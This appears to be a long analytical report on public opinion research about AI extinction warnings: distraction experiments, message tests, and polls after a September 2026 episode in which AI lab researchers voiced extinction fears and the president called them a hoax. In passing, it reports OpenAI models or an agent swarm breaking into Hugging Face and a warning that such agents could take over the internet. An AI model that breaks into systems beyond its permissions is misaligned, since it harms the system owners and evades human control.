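| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
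| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If extinction headlines distracted people, the effects on ratings of present harms would be negative. Six of the seven are positive, although only one of those is clearly more than chance. The exception is a drop of 0.42 in the perceived impact of present harms, which only just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The drop was probably a fluke, because it did not recur in the third experiment, which was larger and had each participant rate every statement instead of one picked at random. Still, the paper's title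 is more definite than its data justify. Hoes and Gilardi are more careful in their results, where they report no "consistent evidence" of systematic distraction, than in their discussion, where they say outright that extinction narratives do not reduce concern about present harms.

Whatever they had read, participants thought AI more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. They rated the impact of the two as roughly equal, which is strange if taken literally. This suggests that people use the upper part of a ten-point scale for anything serious, and that such ratings are a poor measure of how much worse they think extinction would be.

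There is little reason to suspect the researchers of favouring those who warn of extinction. The blog post *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes* accepts the finding but criticises Hoes for announcing it with the phrase "sci-fi doom", so any bias probably ran the other way. The post argues more broadly that worries about AI tend to reinforce each other. The first experiment fits this, since the extinction headlines also made people think AI more capable of present harms. In the third experiment, that effect was weaker and no longer significant.

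These results are strong evidence against the idea that readers who hear about extinction stop caring about bias or lost jobs. But a person can rate two dangers eight out of ten each, while newspapers have limited front-page space and legislatures have limited days in session. Extinction warnings could therefore still displace other concerns about AI in news coverage and legislation.

### Agendas, money and law

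Many critics who call extinction warnings a distraction are concerned about their effect on institutions rather than on individual readers. *Big bang, low bar* (2024) quotes a 2023 editorial in which *Nature*'s editors urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* (2024), the House of Lords held that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from nearer dangers such as cyber attacks and disinformation. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the machine-learning researcher Tim van Erven calls vague talk of extinction a "smokescreen" for more urgent problems. Van Erven regretted taking part in a survey of AI researchers that asked about extinction. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that it was worth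 finding out whether most researchers share the concern, though not to the exclusion of everything else.

Headline experiments can't test this version of the claim. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on humanlike descriptions of AI, concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's result leaves open how extinction talk affects institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The essay on the Digital Compact argues that wealthy countries worry about future suffering while ignoring actual suffering elsewhere, and cites misinformation campaigns in Kenya that predate today's chatbots. Hoes and Gilardi's participants were all American or British, and their responses to five headlines can't test that argument.

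Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who study technology and society at universities in Fribourg and Karlsruhe, argue that extinction talk is already producing political lock-in, meaning that early decisions will narrow the later ones. They give these examples:

- In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the Center for AI Safety's warning about extinction to the European Parliament.
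- In October 2024 the Commission appointed Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who warns of extinction, to chair one of the working groups on its code of practice for general-purpose AI.
- The Center for AI Safety helped to draft SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for AI models, set up an oversight board and made large technology companies legally liable.

The examples show that politicians listened to people who fear extinction. They don't show that anything was locked in, or that any measure against present harms failed as a result. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047. Bareis and colleagues also say that the investor Marc Andreessen's ties to Vice President JD Vance helped move the extinction agenda into the centre of American policymaking. That seems backwards, because Andreessen has called the spread of AI a moral obligation and "far from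 a risk that we should fear".

Most of the paper by Bareis and colleagues is a review of 81 peer-reviewed articles on AI and existential risk. They found that many of the articles define artificial general intelligence (AI that matches humans across most tasks) poorly, and that almost none discuss the chips, energy, ownership and politics on which any future AI depends. This is a fair criticism of the academic work, but it doesn't measure what legislators or funders did. To connect the literature to policy, they argue that public attention is limited, so attention to one possible future is taken from another future or from a present problem. That would follow if the total were fixed, but governments' total attention to AI has grown enormously since 2022, and extinction talk may have contributed to that.

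Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, take the distraction argument apart premise by premise. Most of them are philosophers, and one, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, so they are not disinterested. In their reconstruction, critics first claim that talk of existential risk has four effects, and then claim that these effects distract from present harms. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would distract anybody:

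- **Hype and investment.** Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. They think ChatGPT explains this better, and that ChatGPT also set off much of the worry about extinction.
- **Executives who dominate the debate and ask to regulate themselves.** Executives signed the extinction statement, but so did academics, politicians and campaigners. Executives have long had the ear of governments in other industries too, and in tobacco and energy they usually played the risks down.
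- **Companies that steer discussion towards the future.** Google took an image generator offline in 2024 because of its biased and historically false pictures, which suggests that companies worry about embarrassment in the present. Whistleblowers accused OpenAI of using contracts to stop staff from reporting safety risks to regulators, which is an odd thing to do if talk of risk is good for business.
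- **Politicians who legislate for the future.** Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed the one on catastrophic risk. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs.

They add that even if all four effects were real, the conclusion would not follow, because rules against present harms may also reduce future risks. They accept that some trade-offs exist. For instance, removing biased material from a model's training data might do nothing to reduce the risk of extinction, and somebody has to decide how much effort to put into it.

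Swoboda and colleagues argue well against the claim that extinction talk caused these effects. Their analysis is less effective against the weaker and more plausible claim that some companies take advantage of extinction talk when it suits them. A company can silence its own staff about safety and still speak in public about distant dangers. Swoboda and colleagues also cite web searches and the funding of ethics organisations as evidence that interest in AI ethics held steady or grew while extinction was in the news. But interest might have grown faster without that coverage.

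Bareis and colleagues treat SB 1047 as a sign that extinction talk shapes policy, while Swoboda and colleagues treat its veto as a sign that such talk doesn't. A bill that fails still uses up hearings, lobbying and press coverage, so the critics have a point about time. But Newsom objected partly that the bill ignored the risks of smaller, specialised models, so he had not forgotten those risks. Settling the matter would require counting grants, staff and legislative hours before and after the big warnings, and comparing them with a reasonable estimate of what would have happened anyway. Neither group did this. The institutional claim remains unproven, and it is more believable for particular bills and budgets than for policy as a whole.

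### Believing, caring and acting

Researchers who report that an extinction warning "worked" may have measured whether people believed that AI might kill everyone, whether they cared, or whether they did anything about it. People can believe the warning without caring much, or care without acting.

Surveys by the research organisation Rethink Priorities provide the clearest evidence that people's estimates of AI risk don't match the priority they give it. In one survey of the American public, the median respondent put the chance of extinction from AI at 15%, and only 13% of respondents put it at zero. Someone who fully believed the 15% estimate would presumably treat it as their main concern. In an earlier survey, 59% agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing this risk should be a global priority, and 26% disagreed.

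David Moss of Rethink Priorities then looked into why people disagree. He recruited 1,101 Americans through Prolific, asked them about the statement, and sorted the written explanations of the 342 who rejected it. An explanation could fall under several headings:

| Reason given | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
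| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| Humans will stay in control | 8.8% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of it | 5.0% |
| It is science fiction | 2.9% |

Fewer than a quarter of the people who rejected the statement said that AI would not cause extinction. More objected to its ranking of AI risk, and many objected to the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war. "It's not nuclear war bad", one wrote. Others named climate change, which the signatories had left out. Respondents below the median age were much more likely than older ones to say that other problems matter more (43.3% against 27.8%). Moss warns that people may invent reasons for a view after they have formed it, and his sample did not represent the whole country. Still, the answers suggest that the signatories lost some support because of the comparison that made their statement memorable.

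They also complicate the claim that extinction warnings distract from other dangers. People don't seem to rate one danger lower after reading about another, but when someone asks them to make preventing extinction a priority, many immediately think about what would have to become a lower priority.

People can also care more about a problem without changing their policy preferences much, as two experiments on other subjects show. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had an AI system help people write stories about their own lives after a policy failure. In one experiment, the story was about a 14-month wait for a medical specialist after cuts to science funding. In the other, it was about a cyberattack on satellites. Compared with people who wrote about an unrelated topic, participants felt both problems were much closer to their own lives, by 0.80 and 0.90 standard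 deviations. Support for protecting satellites rose by 0.67 standard deviations, but support for science funding rose by only 0.10, which could easily be chance. The researchers used different policy questions in the two experiments, so the results are not strictly comparable, but making a danger feel close was clearly not enough by itself to change policy preferences.

Warnings about AI can have equally uneven effects. Hou and colleagues' Doomsday packet made readers more pessimistic about AI's effect on society but did not clearly change their views on losing control of AI.

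### Moving people's estimates

In March 2026 Nate Soares spoke at Harvard University about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He talked for about 13 minutes, spent 35 minutes in conversation with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher who raised counterarguments, and then took questions. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), Kestin and Soares asked the audience to estimate existential risk from AI before and after the event. They were therefore studying their own event, and Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had an interest in showing that his argument persuades people.

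About 180 people came, and 89 of them completed both surveys. They picked one of seven bands for the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power if companies carry on largely unimpeded. The median answer moved from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, or from 50% to 70% using the midpoints. This exaggerates the change in opinion, because when the bands are wide, a few people near the middle can shift the median by a whole band. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of the audience did not change their answer.

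People who knew little about the subject changed their estimates most. Of the 15 who had heard a little about it before, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it, and the group's average rose by 12 points. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have got more out of the counterarguments, but two people are too few to tell.

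This audience was far from typical. People who go to hear about a book with that title are already interested, and their median estimate before the talk was ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave in a 2023 survey, though the survey question didn't assume that companies would be unimpeded. Agreement that the risk should be a global priority had little room to grow, and rose from 93% before Soares spoke to 96% afterwards. There was also no control group, and some people may have felt they ought to raise their answer after an hour of argument. The event shows that a long and careful presentation can change the views of interested newcomers, at least immediately afterwards.

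Short written arguments change opinion much less. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (2024) reports what Katja Grace calls a "small and scrappy poll", which she ran with Nathan Young after they wrote up the main arguments for AI risk. Across four rounds, they asked about 570 Americans how likely advanced AI was to cause extinction or substantially disempower humanity, showed each person one argument, and asked again.

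In the first round of the study, which listed counterarguments under each argument, 21 of 40 participants lowered their estimate of the risk, 7 raised it and 12 did not change it. Some of those who lowered it had called the argument fairly compelling. In the main round, which had 500 participants and no counterarguments, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. The average estimate rose by about 1.3%.

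One of the poll's supposed arguments for a threat to humanity was a decoy that said only that AI might contribute a lot to making music. It ranked third from the bottom at raising participants' estimates, but third from the top when they rated how compelling the arguments were. Their answers also depended on whether they typed a number, moved a slider or pressed a button. The layout of the page can change answers by more than 1.3%, so a shift of that size is hard to take seriously.

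The counterarguments might explain part of the contrast with Harvard. Kestin raised objections too, but Soares was there to answer them, while Grace and Young's participants read objections without replies. One commenter suggested adding replies to see whether the effect would disappear. If it did, people warning of extinction would have to keep answering their critics, and a one-sentence statement would not be enough.

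The most effective arguments were about familiar human processes getting out of control. One example, from *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, was that AI will speed up the invention of other dangerous technologies and make them available to more people. Arguments about new and hostile agents, such as the second species argument, were less effective. The appeal to expert opinion was the least effective, which Grace found striking because people in the debate use it constantly.

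A commenter on the post offered a simple explanation for that last result. Those participants had read that experts give extinction a substantial chance, "e.g. 5%". The average participant had started at 24% and the median participant at 11%, so participants who trusted the experts should have lowered their estimates. The poll therefore doesn't show that people ignore experts, and it may even show that they listen to them.

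### Messages that move people to act

Campaigners mostly want action, and they have begun to test whether their messages prompt it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025 for *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They work for the Seismic Foundation and the Centre for Future Generations, which want the public to press for AI regulation, and for the consultancy Blue State. All three organisations were testing messages for a cause they support. They accept that AI could cause extinction, so they had no motive to make extinction warnings fail.

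The survey tested 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes, to find which would make people most likely to take actions such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages. On average, each person saw each message about three times, always alongside different ones. Jobs ranked first, followed by children. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, while inequality and mental health did badly. Existential risk came last overall and last or second to last in most groups, though it ranked fourth among 18- to 24-year-olds.

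This method, called maximum difference scaling, is good at separating messages that people would rate highly if asked about each one separately. But it only ranks messages against each other, so one has to come last even if all of them would lead people to protest. It also records only what people find compelling on a screen, and nobody in the study signed or wrote anything. In focus groups run by Trippenbach and colleagues, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The winning message may therefore be better at making people care than at making them act.

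The researchers suggest three psychological reasons why the extinction message failed: people avoid thinking about death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they engage poorly with dangers that have no link to their own lives. The test can't distinguish between these reasons. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, which counts somewhat against the first reason, since they are about mass death too. The lack of a personal link fits better. It would also explain why the extinction message came last even though, as the researchers note, about 60% of people in various polls say they are concerned about losing control of AI, about as many as worry about AI and jobs.

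Survey results look different when the question is about a company's liability rather than extinction. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that opposes federal attempts to stop states from regulating AI. They found that 70% would impose heavy penalties on a company whose AI persuaded a depressed teenager to commit suicide, and 69% on one whose AI went rogue and shut down a power plant, so a loss of control drew about as much support for penalties as harm to a child. A blackout is far less severe than extinction, but people can picture it, and the question gave them a company to hold responsible.

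Toscano and Stone also ran an experiment on voting. They asked people whether a candidate's position on AI would make them more or less likely to support that candidate, and assigned the candidate's party and position at random. People said they would be more likely to support a candidate of either party who wanted to make companies liable for harm to children. Toscano and Stone did not test a candidate who warned of extinction, and they advise readers to be skeptical of what people say about changing their vote.

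In the summer of 2026, the research firm Engagious tried to build a case for regulation that mentioned catastrophe and still persuaded both conservatives and liberals. It ran dial tests, in which participants turn a dial to show their reaction to a message as they hear it, with groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) does not name a client or report the number of participants or the size of any effect, so its conclusions deserve less weight than those of the larger studies.

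In the first round, in July, Engagious used a script that cited warnings from AI company heads Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as a reason to worry about catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, in August, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of OpenAI's models breaking into Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. According to Engagious, participants stopped treating future dangers as implausible fearmongering, and conservatives grudgingly accepted regulation, though they still preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general.

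The incident probably helped, but Engagious had also replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising, and added an admission that the danger sounds like science fiction. Any of these changes might have made the script more believable. A cleaner test would change only the reason for worry and randomly assign people to one of the two versions.

In the first round, participants supported all six regulations that Engagious described, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. These included government tests of AI systems, compulsory reports of incidents and a "kill switch" for emergencies. This finding matters more for policy than the choice of messenger. If it holds in larger samples, campaigners could win support for such measures without persuading anyone that humanity might die out. The extinction warning could still be useful to them, because people may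 accept a kill switch on general grounds but refuse the greater sacrifices of, for example, a long pause in development. Engagious did not report testing a pause.

### One warning at a time

The tests suggest that extinction warnings can raise people's estimates of the danger, especially among people new to the subject, without lowering concern about present harms. But short texts have small effects, and people who believe the warning often rank other problems higher. Accounts of concrete harm seem better at moving people to act, though no one has shown this by measuring what people did afterwards.

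None of these studies can show whether repeated warnings reduce trust. The researchers asked for people's views within minutes or hours of a single text, talk or session, and did not follow up weeks later. Hoes and Gilardi barred anyone who had taken part in one of their experiments from the later ones, which is good practice for their purpose but means that nobody read their headlines in more than one experiment.

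By 2024 most participants had probably already come across warnings about AI, so the experiments measured the effect of further warnings. Five more headlines still raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, which is weak evidence that earlier warnings had not completely used up people's trust. The result doesn't show whether the same headlines would have had twice the effect on people who had never seen such warnings.

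One respondent who rejected the extinction statement in Moss's study remembered writing a research paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, "and here we are 39 years later". This is a clear example of the cry-wolf reaction, but Moss grouped it with answers saying that AI is not a threat yet, and nobody knows how common the reaction is. To find out, researchers would have to give one group several warnings over a few months, including some with dates that pass without incident, give another group only the final warning, and compare how much each group believes that final warning.

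## The extinction warnings of September 2026

The largest field test so far of alarm and disbelief about AI happened by accident in September 2026. Americans who had been hearing about extinction from AI for more than three years heard about it again from people inside AI companies, and then heard their president call it a hoax. Pollsters questioned thousands of them over the next five weeks. There was no control group, and the same people were also hearing news about hacking incidents and data centres in those months, so nobody can isolate the effect of the warnings.

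### Two posts on 8 September

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving the AI industry after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He had worked on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, that neither company was acting responsibly, and that both were racing towards self-improving superintelligence.

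Coxon's accusation was narrower than it sounded, as Stanciuc pointed out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure of competition, not fake, and said that researchers see the hazards but carry on because they expect a rival to move faster if they stop. He had worked at Anthropic for only four months, and he told Axios in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) that he had not seen it compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared that a company under pressure to race would have to "cut corners" in future.

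Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied on X the same day. "Jacob is correct here", he wrote, adding that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He gave his estimate of more than 10% within a decade, and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. In a passage quoted by NDTV, he called the risk from present models low. He was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and said it was happening faster than Anthropic had thought. Lichtenberg reported in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026) that two other safety researchers at the company, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, also backed Coxon's account.

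Coxon's post makes a claim about AI and a claim about what its builders believe. Anyone with access to the staff could check the second claim now, without waiting for 2030. The public agreement of three colleagues is decent evidence that some insiders think this way, but it doesn't show how many do. A confidential staff survey would give a much better estimate.

Coxon and Hubinger were also talking about different periods. Coxon's "end of the decade" was about four years away, while Hubinger's ten years run to 2036, and he didn't say how much of his 10% falls before 2030. Someone could accept Hubinger's figure and still think Coxon's date is far too early.

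The company heads soon joined in. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a 3,800-word essay calling for slower development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI backed him that weekend. According to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), Amodei worried that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face "could be capable of taking over the entire internet". This is the closest anyone in the episode came to a dated warning that people can check soon, since the period ends in September 2027. But Amodei was predicting a capability, so a year without such a takeover would not refute him. Evaluators would have to test whether such agents could carry one out.

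### Reach and reporting

Coxon's post had over 150 million views by 10 September, according to *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026). Jan Leike's post drew 6.1 million when he left OpenAI in 2024 with a very similar complaint. Mrinank Sharma, who resigned from Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 and warned that "the world is in peril", reached roughly 1 million.

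These figures count views, and one user can account for several, but Fortune (2026) reported that Coxon's posts had reached "more than 100 million people overnight". A poll reported in Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) gives a better idea of how far the news spread. In it, 69% of 1,277 adults said they had followed news about major AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight. Respondents may exaggerate how closely they follow the news, and the question wasn't specifically about Coxon, but the story had clearly spread well beyond X.

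Lichtenberg suggests that the post spread so far through an "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a self-reinforcing process in which a belief seems more and more plausible simply because people keep hearing it. A cascade can start from something as trivial as the hour a post went up, and it can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. If that is what happened, the size of Coxon's audience is no evidence that he was more credible than Leike or Sharma. The size of his audience may also make agreement look more widespread than it is, so polls are a better guide to opinion than view counts.

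Journalists changed some of the claims they reported. In Forlini's headline, Coxon claims that AI could kill everyone by 2030, whereas Coxon's post reported what the builders of AI believe. He may well share the belief, but the headline turns his account of other people's views into a personal forecast with a deadline, which critics could hold against him in 2031. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, dropped the "more than" from Hubinger's estimate and added the condition "without proper safeguards". With that condition, the estimate sounds like a forecast of what happens if nobody takes precautions, which is less alarming than what Hubinger wrote. Maxwell did keep Hubinger's point that current risks are low.

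Some critics objected to the number itself. Gold (2026) argues in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that most non-technical people, including journalists, will take "10%" from the head of alignment science as an expert estimate. He points out that nobody has ever observed an extinction caused by AI and that no field has a record of predicting one. Axios similarly observed that 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside a lab, but passengers would hear it very differently if Boeing's head of safety gave those odds for the next generation of aircraft.

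Gold is right that the figure is a personal judgement. Hubinger wrote "I personally think", though few people who see only a headline will know that. But a rough number isn't reassuring, and most passengers would still want to get off a plane if Boeing's head of safety said the one in ten was only a hunch.

Several journalists complained that Coxon had given them nothing to check. Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear", and Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said he had revealed no non-public information about either company. Forlini agreed that he offered no proof, named no project to shut down and proposed no legislation. The last point is slightly unfair, because Coxon did say that preventing a global race might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". The rest of the complaint holds, since his post adds some information about the mood inside two companies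 but very little about the danger. Forlini still called the danger an incredibly serious issue, and wanted more detail for that reason.

### A hoax, a psyop and a failed prophecy

President Trump answered on Monday 14 September with a series of posts on his own social network. He called the idea that AI would take over and destroy humanity a "HOAX", ABC News reported. He described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that pleased only China, and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. The same day he phoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, while Huang was being interviewed on stage, and told the audience over the speaker that robots would not take over.

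Trump and his allies made several accusations, most of which had nothing to do with whether earlier predictions came true. The clearest accusation of failed predictions came a week later, in a post of 21 September reported in Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings* (2026). Trump wrote that the people now warning about AI were the same ones who had said "We'll all be dead in twelve years because of Global Warming".

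This is a straightforward crying-wolf argument, and it fails on the details. Trump named nobody, and it's hard to see whom he could have meant. Coxon and Hubinger are AI researchers, not climate forecasters. The twelve years probably go back to 2018, when the UN's climate panel reported that carbon dioxide emissions would have to fall by about 45% by 2030 to hold warming to 1.5°C. Some politicians and campaigners exaggerated this into a claim that we had twelve years to save the planet. But the panel didn't predict that everyone would be dead, and the twelve years don't end until 2030.

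The computer scientist Cal Newport gives a more relevant example in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. He recalls hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement. That prediction concerned the same technology and mechanism that worry Hubinger, and it was wrong. But one recollection about an unnamed engineer is little evidence about Coxon or Hubinger.

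David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, has blamed alarm about AI on a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden officials, according to *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026). After Coxon's post, Sacks and his co-hosts on the podcast *All-In* suggested that the reaction was a coordinated "psyop", or psychological operation, tied to the election season and to growing competition from open-source AI. Coxon posted exactly eight weeks before the midterm elections, but timing alone can't show coordination. That would take evidence such as messages or payments, and the warning could be true even if the reaction was coordinated.

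Trump also questioned the motives of the company heads, or at least their business sense. He asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". If he is right that the regulation would ruin them, the warnings are unlikely to be marketing, since critics who suspect marketing expect the companies to profit from the alarm. The two accusations can't both be the main explanation, though critics could still argue that the companies want only mild rules that hurt smaller rivals.

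The remaining comparisons were partisan. Trump listed AI warnings as a hoax alongside his two impeachments and the investigation into his campaign's links with Russia, and he accused Democrats of stoking the panic. The impeachments and the investigation were disputes about what he had done. Nobody in them had forecast a disaster, so they aren't evidence that anyone forecasts badly. The comparisons gave his supporters a reason to associate the warnings with Democrats.

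### What the pollsters asked

Polls of Americans about AI and the end of humanity had produced very different results before September. In a Yahoo/YouGov poll in October 2025, the figure was 53% on a question about AI destroying humanity. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026 in which 27% called extinction from AI likely.

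Two large polls followed Coxon's post. The research firm Public First questioned 2,064 adults online for Politico between 13 and 15 September, and Trump's posts appeared in the middle of the fieldwork. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that 17% thought AI was almost certain to destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. On 30 September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% said they were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

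Someone who lines these figures up by date could easily see a wave of fear:

| Poll | Date in 2026 | Question, in substance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | March | Are you concerned that a technology will end the human race? | 41% |
| The Argument | May–June | Is it likely that AI will make humanity extinct? | 27% |
| Politico | September | How great is the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity? | 63% at least moderate |
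| Quinnipiac University Poll | September | How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival? | 73% very or somewhat |

But the same person could give all these answers without changing her mind. If she agrees with Hubinger that the chance of extinction is a little over 10%, she would say that extinction is not likely, but she might well call the risk moderate or significant and would say she is concerned. She would count towards the 63% and the 73% but not the 27%. The YouGov question in March is also different, because it covers any technology and would include people who fear nuclear weapons.

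The totals also depend on which answers the pollsters add together. Without "moderate", Politico's 63% falls to 37%, and without "somewhat concerned", Quinnipiac's 73% falls to 38%. The headline of Landymore (2026), *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, misrepresents the Politico poll. People who see a moderate risk aren't necessarily terrified, and one poll can't show that opinion has changed, as "now" implies.

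Jain's headline goes too far in the other direction. Only 6% of voters in that poll named AI as one of their two most important issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI off their list. This fits the surveys in which people believed in the risk but ranked other problems higher. But a voter who ranks AI third, behind prices and health care, still cares about it.

People may also fear for humanity without accepting Coxon's particular account. When Quinnipiac asked people which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. Many of the 73% may therefore have been thinking of human misuse, such as terrorists using chatbots, although the third who worried more about autonomous AI is still a large share. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own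 to harm people, but such harm could fall far short of extinction.

### Distrust without disbelief

Quinnipiac also found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. If 73% were concerned about survival, at least 47% of Americans must have been both concerned and distrustful, because the two shares add up to 147%. They differ from the villagers in the fable, who stop fearing the wolf because they stop trusting the boy.

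Other answers support this. In the Politico poll, about half thought AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill humanity believe what they say, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% said AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society. People seem less willing to trust the companies to control the danger than to describe it. None of these pollsters asked whether earlier warnings had made respondents more sceptical, so a cry-wolf effect could still exist among those who thought the warnings were marketing.

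### Questions asked more than once

To find out whether opinion moved, pollsters have to repeat the same question in the same words. A few did:

| Question | Earlier | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac: AI will do more harm than good in my daily life | 55% (March 2026) | 53% |
| Reuters/Ipsos: AI is having a negative impact on society | 36% (August 2026) | 39% |
| YouGov: concerned about AI ending humanity, liberals | 42% (2023) | 61% |
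| YouGov: the same, conservatives | 45% (2023) | 44% |

Quinnipiac calls its result little changed. The Hugging Face incident, Coxon's post and the president's reply all came between the two polls, and the share of pessimists fell by two points, which is too little to mean anything. The large increase had come earlier. Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported that the March figure was up 11 points from the previous April. Gallup (2026) also found that attitudes to AI became less favorable in 2026 after two years of improvement, most of all among young adults.

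However, the Quinnipiac question is about daily life. A person could come to fear extinction in ten years and still expect AI to be useful next week. The flat result is therefore good evidence that the September warnings did not turn Americans against AI in general, but only weak evidence about whether they raised fears of extinction.

Reuters described its figure of 39% as the highest since polling on the question began in March. The poll has a margin of error of 3 points, and if the August poll was about the same size, the margin for the difference between them is a little over 4 points. The 3-point rise could easily be due to chance. Half the respondents were unsure or gave no answer, so opinion could have shifted much more than it did.

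YouGov asked directly about the end of humanity, and the change among liberals on that question is far too big to be chance. But it took place over three years, and some of it came before Coxon's post. YouGov had already reported in 2025 that more Americans were worried about AI ending the human race than in March of that year.

Polls in October show that general unease about AI lasted at least a month. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports a poll, published on 8 October, in which 64% said AI is developing too fast. WOAI's *Poll Shows Americans Wary Of AI's Impact On Society* (2026) reports that 57% of the 2,545 adults questioned by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos between 9 and 13 October called AI bad for society. In the same poll, 73% saw a high risk that AI would lead to hacking of secure systems, and 65% feared large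 job losses. Because these polls measured worries about AI in general, they can't show whether the fear of extinction outlasted the headlines. To find out, pollsters would have to repeat Politico's or Quinnipiac's question about survival.

### A party question

In 2023 conservatives were slightly more likely than liberals to worry about AI ending humanity. By September 2026 liberals were 17 points more likely to worry, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. The partisan shift had begun before Trump posted anything about a hoax, so his posts do not fully explain it. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) tracked confidence that AI would act in the public interest. Between late 2024 and August 2026, confidence fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans,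 while the overall figure hardly moved from 46%.

As that stable average shows, a national poll result can stay flat while two large groups change their minds in opposite directions. The same could be true of Quinnipiac's 53%.

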